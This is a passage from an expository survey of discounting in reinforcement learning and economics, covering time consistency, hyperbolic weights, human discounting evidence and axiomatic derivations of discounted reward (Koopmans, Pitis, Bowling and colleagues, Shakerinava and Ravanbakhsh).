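Their explanation is overfitting. If γ is high, the best policy depends heavily on the transition probabilities, so chance patterns in a small data set can determine which policy the agent picks. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so there is only one such policy if no rewards tie. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. With ten states and two actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies once γ is close enough to 1, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state.

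They also prove an upper bound on the loss from planning with an inaccurate model and a lower γ. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first bounds the loss from using the wrong discount factor, and falls to zero as the planning γ approaches the true one. The second bounds the loss from errors in the model, and grows with the planning γ but shrinks as the agent collects more data. An intermediate γ should therefore be best, and the best γ should rise with the amount of data. For small problems the bound is close to the largest possible loss, so the experiments are better evidence of how much the choice of γ matters.

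Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each action led to one of five possible next states. For every MDP, they simulated 1,000 data sets of each size, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured how much value each resulting policy lost in the true MDP. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. The same relationship held in almost every individual MDP. An agent can choose a suitable discount factor by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and testing the policy on the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every data size.

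The best γ is probably lower in random MDPs than in most problems. When an action can lead to any of five states out of ten, its effects fade within a few steps, and an agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. But a similar pattern appeared in a larger problem with an accurate simulator, where the agent could sample only a limited number of possible futures. Looking ahead an intermediate number of steps gave the highest reward, and the best number of steps grew as the agent sampled more futures. As in reward centering, a γ chosen this way is a setting of the algorithm, not a measure of impatience.

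### Why consistency requires powers of one number

A constant interest rate or a constant chance of stopping gives weights of γᵗ, but impatience could follow any curve. Strotz found a reason for the same form that holds no matter why the agent discounts, as long as the weights depend only on the delay.

Let d(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with d(0) = 1, and suppose the agent uses the same weights at every date. Time consistency means that a plan preferred now is still preferred later when nothing but the date has changed. Consider a choice between a reward of x at date n and a reward of y at date n + 1. At date 0, the agent prefers x when d(n)x is greater than d(n + 1)y, or equivalently when

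x/y > d(n + 1)/d(n)

One step later both rewards are one step closer, and the agent prefers x when

x/y > d(n)/d(n − 1)

If the two ratios on the right differ, there are rewards for which x/y lies between them, and the agent changes its mind about those rewards as the step passes. Consistency therefore requires the ratio of each weight to the previous one to be the same at every delay. Since d(0) = 1, this ratio is d(1). If we call it γ, then d(n) = γⁿ. (The proof divides by weights and so assumes they are positive. An agent that gives no weight to the next step must also give none to any later step, which is the case γ = 0.)

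Conversely, if the weights are γⁿ with γ above 0, the ranking of plans stays the same as time passes, because each step divides the weight of every future reward by γ.

Strotz considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a period in continuous time. Under the best plan, the marginal utility of consumption times its weight is the same at every date. The consumer will still choose this plan later only if the weights decline at the same proportional rate from the new viewpoint as from the old one, so the rate has to be constant. He also showed that this holds however enjoyment at one date depends on consumption at other dates, provided the passage of time changes only the weights.

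Ramsey noted in 1928 that if people discounted at a higher rate for the first fifty years, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. He concluded that only a constant rate was compatible with his assumption that successive generations have the same preferences.

The weights 1/(1 + n) fail the test, because the first ratio of successive weights is 1/2 and the second is 2/3. In the two-reward example, an agent with these weights values the 10 at 3.33 and takes the 5. If both rewards are ten steps further away, it values the 5 at 0.45 and the 10 at 0.77, so it plans to wait for the 10, but it will reverse this choice when the 5 is about to arrive. An exponential discounter makes the same choice at both distances.

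Consistency requires the weights to be powers of one number γ, but it doesn't require γ to be below 1. Over any finite period, an agent that weights all dates equally (γ = 1) is consistent, and so is one with γ = 1.1. The choice of γ has to be justified by one of the other reasons for discounting.

### Weights tied to dates

The proof assumes that weights depend only on delay, but they can also depend on the calendar date. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday. The first reason gets stronger as the day approaches, while the second doesn't change. He put effects of the date itself into the utility function, where they can't cause inconsistency.

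Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds by letting the agent use a new list of weights at every date. They show that the agent is consistent in all environments exactly when each later list is a positive constant multiple of the original list over the remaining dates. Such lists are consistent because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change any choice. Conversely, for any two future dates, there are rewards between which the agent is indifferent under its original weights. A consistent agent must remain indifferent later, so the ratio of the two weights can't change. If the weights also depend only on delay, they must again be powers of one number.

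Many other weightings satisfy the general condition. An agent that counts every reward equally until a fixed date and ignores later rewards is consistent, but one that always looks exactly ten steps ahead isn't, because the end of its horizon moves as time passes. The weights 1/(1 + t) are also consistent if t is the date rather than the delay from the present. An agent with these weights gives the next step's reward half the weight of the current one at date 0, and 11/12 of the weight at date 10. It becomes more patient with age, as Lattimore and Hutter suggest people do.

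An agent with such weights may need to act differently in the same state at different dates, so a stationary policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal unless the state includes the date. Exponential discounting follows from requiring the agent both to treat every date alike and to stick to its plans. Koopmans's stationarity axiom, a classic condition on preferences over time, is closely related. Small violations do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the sum of the changes in the weights from one date to the next, so rounding errors in γᵗ can't ruin a plan.

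### The gym membership

The behavior of an agent with inconsistent weights depends on how it deals with its own future choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying gives a reward of −1, after which the agent can exercise or go home. Exercising gives −16, followed one step later by benefits worth 30. Going home always gives 0. A reward delayed by t steps has weight 1/(1 + t).

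At the start, the value of buying and then exercising is

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

This is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the value of continuing is

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now going home is better. An exponential discounter would not buy the membership and then leave. It buys only if the discounted value of exercising exceeds the price, which happens when γ is above about 0.59, and for those values of γ exercising is still worthwhile when the time comes.

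Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent follows the plan that is best from the starting point, even after its preferences change. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent works out the best plan afresh in each state and takes the first action of that plan, without considering that it may later abandon it. It buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given those choices. It foresees that it would skip the exercise, so it goes home without buying.

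The resolute agent gets 1, the sophisticated agent 0 and the naive agent −1, as judged from the start. Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. With other weights, a resolute agent may need to remember how much time has passed, because the action it should take in a state can depend on when it gets there.

Strotz had described similar behaviour under other names. He called people who don't notice their inconsistency spendthrifts. Those who do notice can either make only plans they will carry out or restrict their future options, which he called precommitment. He spread his own nine-month salary over twelve months, even though he gave up interest he could have used. The sophisticated agent at the gym would accept any loss below 1 at the start in exchange for a contract that forced it to exercise. Strotz thought people would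 precommit more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. He didn't consider the conflict between present and future preferences irrational, and thought a rational person only has to take it into account.

Naive planning can do much more damage than a wasted membership. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop and collect 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it counts only the current and next rewards, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and collects 3/4. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a similar case in which a smoker always intends to quit soon, never does, and dies painfully.

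A sophisticated agent would stop in Lattimore and Hutter's example, but its preferences don't determine when. It could stop at odd-numbered steps, since it knows it would not stop at the step after an odd one. By the same reasoning, it could stop at even-numbered steps. The first policy yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. Both fit the agent's predictions about itself, which is one reason Lattimore and Hutter recommend avoiding inconsistent weights.

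### Evidence from people's choices

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experiment by Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson as evidence of this pattern. No γ can produce both preferences, because the first requires a daily discount factor above 0.909 and the second requires one below 0.909. Hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt), with t in days, produce both for any k above 0.1.

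The 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues collects many results of this kind. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, the typical respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. These answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Frederick and colleagues also compared estimates across studies and found that the decline in rates over longer delays disappears when they leave out horizons of a year or less. This suggests a sharp drop in weight near the present more than a smooth hyperbola. They also report that people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses, which weights that depend only on delay cannot explain.

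According to Pitis, the review concludes that the discounted sum "has little empirical support" as a description of people. He adds that this doesn't refute the discounted sum as a standard of rationality, because people regularly violate such standards. Strotz took a similar view, guessing that most people are born with weights that fall too steeply near the present and that upbringing teaches them to plan consistently.

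Later work suggests that the anomalies are widespread. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested more than 13,000 people in 61 countries and found that several anomalies occurred at similar rates across countries. People with lower incomes didn't differ significantly from others, which counts against Strotz's speculation that inconsistent planning is especially common among the poor.

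In most such experiments, however, people answer all the questions on one day, so the results show that choices depend on how close the rewards are, but not that anyone changes their mind. Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency: Stationarity and Time Invariance*, asked the same people again at a later date. At least half of them were time consistent, and a quarter of these had given answers on a single day that an exponential discounter wouldn't give. About half of the inconsistent people had given no such answers on a single day. A reversal between "today or tomorrow" and "day 30 or day 31" is therefore an unreliable sign that a person will abandon a plan, since someone whose weights are tied to dates can reverse in this way and still keep to the plan.

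### Uncertain risks and hyperbolic weights

Hyperbolic weights can also be a reasonable response to risk. Peter Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers someone who may lose a future reward before it arrives. If the loss has a known, constant rate λ, the chance that the reward survives until time t is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. But suppose the person doesn't know λ and has an exponential probability distribution over it with mean k. The chance of survival is then the average of e^(−λt) over all possible rates:

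∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), where the integral runs from 0 to infinity

These are exactly the hyperbolic weights. They fall more slowly at long delays because a reward with a high rate of loss would probably have been lost early, so one that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate.

This explains the shape of the weights, but it doesn't justify changing one's plans. Someone who reaches date s with the reward intact should consider lower values of λ more likely than before. By Bayes' rule, the weight on date t becomes (1 + ks)/(1 + kt). This is a constant multiple of the original weight, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

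At the gym, with k = 1, an agent that discounts for this reason starts with the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 and buys the membership. After it gets through one step, it gives the benefits a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Exercising is now worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent exercises. It would go home only if it ignored the evidence from the first step and kept its original beliefs about the risk.

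## Deriving discounted rewards from axioms about preference

Strotz's argument for constant discounting assumes an agent that already adds up weighted rewards. One can instead start with only the agent's preferences, place a few conditions on them, and prove that the agent must choose as if it had rewards and discount factors. Economists first did this for streams of consumption, and computer scientists later adapted the method to MDPs.

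### Utility for whole trajectories

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also applies when the outcomes are trajectories. A lottery might then give a 30% chance of one trajectory and a 70% chance of another. Every trajectory has a utility if the agent's preferences between such lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, though it may be indifferent between them.
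- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if it gets C otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The axioms don't relate the utilities of trajectories that have steps in common. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes a process in which an agent takes one of two routes to a junction and then goes to one of two destinations. The axioms allow the agent to rank the four possible trajectories in any order. It might prefer one destination after the first route and the other after the second, so at the junction it would have to remember which route it took.

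One can still write any utility as a sum. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define the reward for a step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the trajectory without any discount factor. But each reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Rewards that depend only on the current step require another axiom.

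### Streams without risk

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) considered preferences over infinite, risk-free streams of consumption. He postulated that small changes to a stream have small effects on its utility, that consumption in the first period can matter, that periods don't complement one another, that a best and a worst stream exist, and that preferences are stationary. He proved that these postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams.

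Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the two most important axioms in a simple form:

- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same consumption, the agent can drop that first period and move everything else one period earlier without changing its preference.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: if two streams differ only in their first two periods, the agent's preference doesn't depend on what they have in common afterwards.

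Initial-tradeoff independence covers only the first two periods, but stationarity extends it to later ones. Together with continuity, this allows one to write the utility of a stream as a sum of separate terms, u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + u₃(c₃) + …, where cₜ is consumption in period t. The terms could still be unrelated to each other. Stationarity relates them, because it requires u₂, u₃, u₄ and so on to rank delayed streams in the same order as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on rank the same streams without the delay. Two sums of this kind that give the same ranking can differ only by added constants and a common positive multiplier. If we call the multiplier γ, each term is γ times the previous one, apart from a constant that affects no choice. The utility is then the discounted sum u(c₁) + γu(c₂) + γ²u(c₃) + …

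Time consistency did not determine whether γ is below 1, but here the existence of a best and a worst stream implies that it is. Suppose better food in the first period raises utility by d. The same improvement in each of the first n periods raises it by d(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹). If γ were 1 or more, this increase would exceed the difference in utility between the best and worst streams for large enough n, which is impossible.

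In *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, Fonseca finds an ethical justification in the condition that the first period can matter. If each period is a generation, the condition prevents a planner from ignoring one generation's starvation on the grounds that infinitely many others will benefit. But this condition alone doesn't require discounting. A planner who compares undiscounted running totals still counts the first generation, but can't rank some pairs of streams, which violates completeness.

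Bleichrodt and colleagues also found that Koopmans had assumed more than he intended. He required the agent to rank every possible stream, which implies that u is bounded, since otherwise some streams would have an infinite discounted sum. They avoid this by requiring the agent to rank only streams that meet two conditions. Each stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and the distant future must not matter too much: a stream that is better or worse than a constant stream must remain so when the constant stream replaces its tail from some late enough period onwards. With these changes, u can be unbounded, and the preferences determine γ uniquely.

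Whether a stream qualifies depends on both u and γ. For example, if γ = 0.9, consumption that grows by 12% a period qualifies when u(c) = √c but not when u(c) = c, because 0.9 × √1.12 is below 1 (about 0.95) but 0.9 × 1.12 is above 1 (about 1.01).

### Discounting that depends on consumption

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended Koopmans's approach to risky streams. He assumed that the agent maximises the expectation of a continuous utility and satisfies stationarity. He also assumed that preferences over risky futures don't depend on what the agent consumes now. These assumptions give a utility of the form

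U = v(c₀) + B(c₀)v(c₁) + B(c₀)B(c₁)v(c₂) + …

where v is the reward for consumption and B is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor can depend on consumption, so what the agent consumes today affects how much it cares about everything later.

To make B constant, Epstein also had to assume that preferences over gambles in the first two periods don't depend on what the agent is certain to consume afterwards. This excludes, for example, an agent for whom low, medium and high consumption have rewards of 0, 0.45 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9, 0.88 and 0.8. Suppose the agent can have medium consumption for certain today, or toss a coin for low or high. If the rest of the stream is worth F, the certain option is worth 0.45 + 0.88F and the coin toss is worth 0.5 + 0.85F. The agent takes the coin toss when F is below about 1.67 and the certain option when F is higher. With a constant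 discount factor, the future would add the same amount to both options and couldn't affect the choice.

This agent cares slightly less about the future when it consumes more today, but its preferences are stable and it has no reason to abandon its plans. It's hard to see why that would be irrational.

Epstein also showed that his agent is impatient for all streams, whereas Koopmans and his collaborators had established impatience only for some. He attributes this stronger result to the presence of risk.

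### Preferences over states and policies

An agent in an MDP chooses actions whose consequences depend on chance and on its own later choices. Pitis argues that trajectories are an awkward basis for its preferences because they leave out what might have happened. For instance, if a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, the trajectory doesn't show what the driver would have done if another car had appeared. Policies alone are also unsuitable, since one policy can be better than another from some states and worse from others. Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state paired with a policy.

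He assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the date or on earlier events. If they do, a modeller can redefine each state as the set of all histories that leave the agent with the same preferences, although this may require infinitely many states.

Pitis then applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over prospects, which gives a utility U(s, Π) to the prospect of starting in state s and following policy Π. Some of the comparisons are hypothetical, because an agent in one state can't choose a prospect that starts in another. Pitis likens them to choices behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose without knowing what position they will occupy, and notes that an agent's designer faces a similar choice. He admits that such preferences are hard to observe.

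Three further axioms concern planning:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies produce the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there. What the policies would do in states that the agent never reaches doesn't matter.
- Dynamic consistency: before taking an action, the agent prefers to continue with policy Π instead of policy Ω exactly when it has the same preference just after the action, before it learns which state it has reached.
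- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility of this plan approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

Dynamic consistency does most of the work. For a given state s and action a, there are two ways to measure the utility of each plan that could follow. One is its utility before the action, U(s, aΠ), where aΠ means taking a and then following Π. The other is its expected utility after the action, E[U(s′, Π)]. By dynamic consistency, both measures rank the plans in the same order. They also rank lotteries over plans in the same order, since a plan can include random choices. But two expected utilities that represent the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and unit, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

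U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Suppose, for example, that three plans have expected utilities of 0, 40 and 100 after the action, and that the worst and best plans have utilities of 10 and 60 before it. After the action, the agent is indifferent between the middle plan and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best plan and a 60% chance of the worst. It must also be indifferent before the action, so the middle plan has a utility of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. For all three plans, the utility before the action is R plus Γ times the utility after it, with R = 10 and Γ = 0.5.

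The axioms don't refer to rewards or addition, yet they imply a version of the Bellman equation. It differs from the usual one only in that Γ can depend on the state and action, whereas γ is fixed in an ordinary MDP. The proof doesn't need horizon continuity, which Pitis uses to show that if an optimal policy exists, so does a stationary optimal policy.

### The cliff example

Every ordinary MDP satisfies Pitis's seven axioms, but he shows with an example that some preferences satisfy them without fitting any fixed γ. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or drop to the next one down, but it can't climb back up. Staying forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that end on the low path:

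- From the middle path, dropping at once is worth 80, and dropping after one more step is worth 70.
- From the high path, dropping at both of the first two steps is worth 70, and doing the same after one more step on the high path is worth 60.

Suppose an MDP with three states and a fixed γ had these values. Let M be the reward for staying on the middle path for a step and H the reward for staying on the high path. The delayed plans require 70 = M + 80γ and 60 = H + 70γ, so

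M − H = 10 − 10γ

This is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path would have a higher reward at every step than staying on the high path, and a higher value if continued forever. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are −2 and −3, and the values are −20 and −30 instead of 0 and 50.

With a variable discount factor, all the utilities fit:

| Step | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
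| Drop from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drop from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

For example, staying on the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and dropping from it immediately is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70.

One more step on the high path halves the differences in utility between the plans that can follow, while one more step on the middle path multiplies them by 0.875. We could infer each factor from choices between lotteries over plans from the same path, so the conflict with a fixed γ doesn't depend on hypothetical comparisons between starting states.

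A modeller can restore a fixed γ by recording in the state the product of all the Γ factors so far, divided by γ once for each step, and multiplying every reward by this number. With γ = 0.9, staying on the high path then earns 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on, and the discounted total is again 50. But the reward for staying now depends on what the agent did in earlier steps.

Pitis sees nothing irrational in the assigned utilities and concludes that a fixed γ is too restrictive. Someone convinced that rational agents must discount at a fixed rate could instead conclude that the axioms are too weak, but they would need to explain why one more step on the high path shouldn't change how much the agent cares about what comes next.

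### Discount factors above 1

Γ must be positive, but it can exceed 1 in some states, because Pitis drops Meyer's and Epstein's assumption that utility is bounded over all trajectories. That assumption rules out larger factors. For example, repeatedly adding a step with a factor of 1.2 to the start of two trajectories with different utilities multiplies the difference in utility by 1.2 each time, so the difference eventually exceeds any bound.

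Pitis replies that some of these trajectories can't occur. He argues that it makes no sense to expect a chess program to evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening pawn move over and over. If a step can happen only once, a factor of 1.2 does no harm.

He also allows a factor above 1 for a step that can recur, provided that long repetitions are unlikely enough. Suppose that an agent who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which it drops to the low path. If staying has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, the utility X of always trying to stay satisfies

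X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

so X = 182.5. The weight on later rewards grows by 20% with each successful step, but the chance of still being on the high path halves. Individual trajectories can have arbitrarily large utilities, much like the prizes in the St Petersburg game, but their average is finite. Whether to allow a factor above 1 for such a step therefore depends on whether one requires every possible trajectory to have a utility below some limit, or only requires expected utilities to be finite.

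### The optimizing MDP

A fixed γ can still describe an agent's best behaviour. Pitis proves that if a utility U satisfies the axioms and has an optimal stationary policy, then for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the optimal utilities:

R(s, a) = U⋆(s, a) − γ E[U⋆(s′)]

Here U⋆(s, a) is the utility of taking a and then following the optimal policy. The formula subtracts the discounted value of the next state from this utility, and the Bellman equation adds it back. The original optimal policy is also optimal in this "optimizing MDP", and its utility from each state is the same as before.

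The agreement may not hold for plans that depart from the optimal policy more than once. The table below compares four plans that start on the high path of the cliff, where the best plan is to drop at both of the first two steps.

| Plan from the high path | Utility | Value when γ = 0.5 | Value when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to the low path at once | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stay for one step, then drop to the low path | 60 | 60 | 60 |
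| Stay on the high path forever | 50 | 50 | −30 |
| Drop to the middle path and stay there | −2 | 60 | −20 |

In both optimizing MDPs, and for every other γ, the value of the plan that ends on the middle path is 10 higher than that of staying on the high path. This causes no trouble while the agent can reach the low path. But if a fence closed off the low path, an agent that maximised the MDP's value would drop to the middle path and stay there, for a utility of −2, when staying on the high path would have given it 50.

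Pitis notes that this could be a serious problem, because real agents rarely find the optimal policy. He proves that, with finitely many states, a policy's loss of utility is a linear function of its loss of value in the optimizing MDP. A policy that loses no value in the MDP therefore loses no utility. But the function differs from policy to policy, so one policy can lose less value than another and still lose more utility.

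Reproducing the optimal policy is a weak test of a reward function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that a designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. Such a reward function gives no information about how good the alternatives are.

### An axiom about delay

Bowling and colleagues base their axioms on preferences over finite histories, which are lists of observations and actions. These preferences don't refer to any particular environment. The environment only determines which histories can occur and how likely they are. Bowling and colleagues want to find a condition under which the reward depends only on the current step.

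The condition compares differences in utility, but it has to refer only to preferences. Suppose we want to say that the advantage of A over B is α times the advantage of C over D:

u(A) − u(B) = α [u(C) − u(D)]

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns each side into an expected utility. The claim about differences is therefore equivalent to indifference between two lotteries:

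- A with probability 1/(1 + α), and otherwise D
- B with probability 1/(1 + α), and otherwise C

Now let t be a single step, and write t·A for the history in which t happens first and A follows. If the agent discounts whatever follows t by a factor γ(t), the advantage of t·A over t·B should be γ(t) times the advantage of A over B. Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. It requires the agent to be indifferent between these two lotteries, for every step t and all A and B:

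- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

With γ(t) = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.526 and 0.474. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 5, and t has no reward of its own. Then t·A is worth 9 and t·B is worth 4.5. The expected utilities are

0.526 × 9 + 0.474 × 5 ≈ 7.1 and 0.526 × 4.5 + 0.474 × 10 ≈ 7.1

If t had a reward, it would add the same amount to both.

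With equal probabilities, the first lottery would be worth 7 and the second 7.25, so the agent would rather delay the worse history. Epstein had identified this preference as a form of discounting in his own model. Temporal γ-indifference measures the preference's strength by how far the probabilities must move from one half to make the agent indifferent. At γ(t) = 1 they stay at one half, because the agent doesn't care which history comes later.

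Bowling and colleagues' Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when there is a utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is any history that follows t, r(t) is a reward, γ(t) is between 0 and 1, and the empty history has a utility of 0. The proof is short. Define r(t) as the utility of t on its own. In the axiom, let A be h and let B be the empty history, and take expected utilities:

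[u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0] / (1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(h)] / (1 + γ(t))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula. If we apply the formula repeatedly, a history of three steps has utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Comparisons between very short histories are enough to find these numbers. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that sorts histories of one and two steps by preference, and then assigns each a utility by finding the lottery between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. If a step is worth 5 when it happens once and 9.5 when it happens twice in a row, its discount factor must be 0.9, because 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. (This calculation fails for a step with a reward of 0, where a different second step would be necessary.)

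Martha White had already proposed discount factors that depend on the transition in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for the practical purpose of covering several kinds of task with one formula. A factor of 1 everywhere gives an undiscounted sum, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, because later rewards then don't affect the value of earlier states. An episodic task with γ = 0.9 that restarts after each episode therefore has variable discounting, since the factor drops to 0 whenever an episode ends. White keeps her factors between 0 and 1, as Bowling and colleagues do. Pitis presents his result as a justification for a slightly more general version of her proposal.

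### Ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach almost the same formula from an axiom that is easier to interpret, which they call memorylessness. The agent's preference between two lotteries over future trajectories doesn't depend on the trajectory that led to the present state. At the junction in their example, the agent prefers the same destination whichever route it took. Their proof is similar to Pitis's. Adding the same step in front of every future trajectory leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, so it can change the utility only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Each step t therefore has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t), and u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) for any trajectory τ that follows.

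They regard their approach as simpler than Pitis's because it adds one axiom while his adds several, and because a finite trajectory is a simpler object than a state paired with a policy. But they have to assume separately that utilities converge when the process never ends.

Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference when γ(t) can be any positive number. The equivalence fails at γ(t) = 0. After a step with a factor of 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures, while memorylessness requires it to keep the preferences it would have without that step. So an episode that ends with a factor of 0 satisfies temporal γ-indifference but not memorylessness.

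A memoryless agent can prefer each part of one trajectory to the corresponding part of another and still prefer the second trajectory as a whole. Suppose two routes lead to a junction. The first has a reward of 2 and multiplies the value of what follows by 0.5, and the second has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. From the junction, the agent can go to a destination worth 10 or one worth 8. Taken separately, the first route and the destination worth 10 are better. But together they are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the second route followed by the destination worth 8 is worth 1 + 1 × 8 = 9.

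Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes every multiplier equal to 1, so that the utility is a plain sum of rewards. For a memoryless agent, they show that additivity is equivalent to indifference between two coin tosses. The tosses combine two beginnings that lead to the same state with two endings that start there. One toss gives either the first beginning with the first ending or the second beginning with the second ending. The other gives either the first beginning with the second ending or the second beginning with the first ending. An additive agent doesn't care how the beginnings and endings are paired, as long as each is equally likely.

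Additivity rules out discounting as a preference, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still reproduce a discount factor by assuming a constant chance that the process ends at each step.

An even stronger axiom, which they call path-obliviousness, applies when only the result matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(final state) − φ(initial state) for some function φ, so any two trajectories between the same states are equally good.

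### What a constant discount factor requires

The coin tosses also show what it takes for γ to be constant. Let t and t′ be two single steps that can each come before histories A and B. One coin toss gives t·A or t′·B, and the other gives t·B or t′·A. By the Markov reward theorem, the difference between their expected utilities is

½ [γ(t) − γ(t′)] × [u(A) − u(B)]

If A and B aren't equally good, the agent is indifferent exactly when both steps have the same discount factor. So for an agent that satisfies the other axioms, γ is constant if and only if the agent is always indifferent to how single steps and continuations are paired. Additivity requires the same indifference for beginnings of any length, including zero, so it also forces γ to be 1.

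The agent on the cliff fails the test. It can either stay on the middle path or drop to it from the high path, and it can then drop to the low path or stay on the middle path forever. If it takes the low path after staying and the middle path after dropping, the two plans are worth 70 and −2, for an average of 34. With the continuations swapped, they are worth 0 and 70, for an average of 35. The agent prefers the second pairing because dropping has a slightly higher discount factor than staying, which gives the better continuation, the low path, more weight after a drop.

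For streams of consumption, Koopmans's initial-tradeoff independence and Epstein's extra condition both prevent what happens now from changing how much later consumption matters. This restriction is plausible for payments at a fixed interest rate, but less so when a step can change how much the agent cares about the future.

The choice of axioms also matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. Pitis suggests estimating a discount factor for each state and action along with the rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function may not adequately capture an agent's preferences unless those preferences satisfy additivity.

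## Preferences that a discounted sum cannot express

If an agent's preferences violate the axioms behind the discounted sum, no reward function can represent them fully. A defender of the discounted sum can add information to the state, which makes the problem larger, or argue that the preferences are irrational, which is hard to do for some of them.

### Three ways to specify a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The states, transitions and discount factor are fixed, and the reward can't depend on earlier steps. Alice can specify the task in three ways:

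- A set of acceptable policies.
- A partial ordering of policies, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest possible value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. A weaker criterion lets the values of acceptable policies differ, as long as each exceeds the value of every unacceptable policy. For an ordering, the values or returns must match Alice's ranking. An ordering can convey more than a goal. For example, Bob can't tell from the goal "reach the exit quickly" whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

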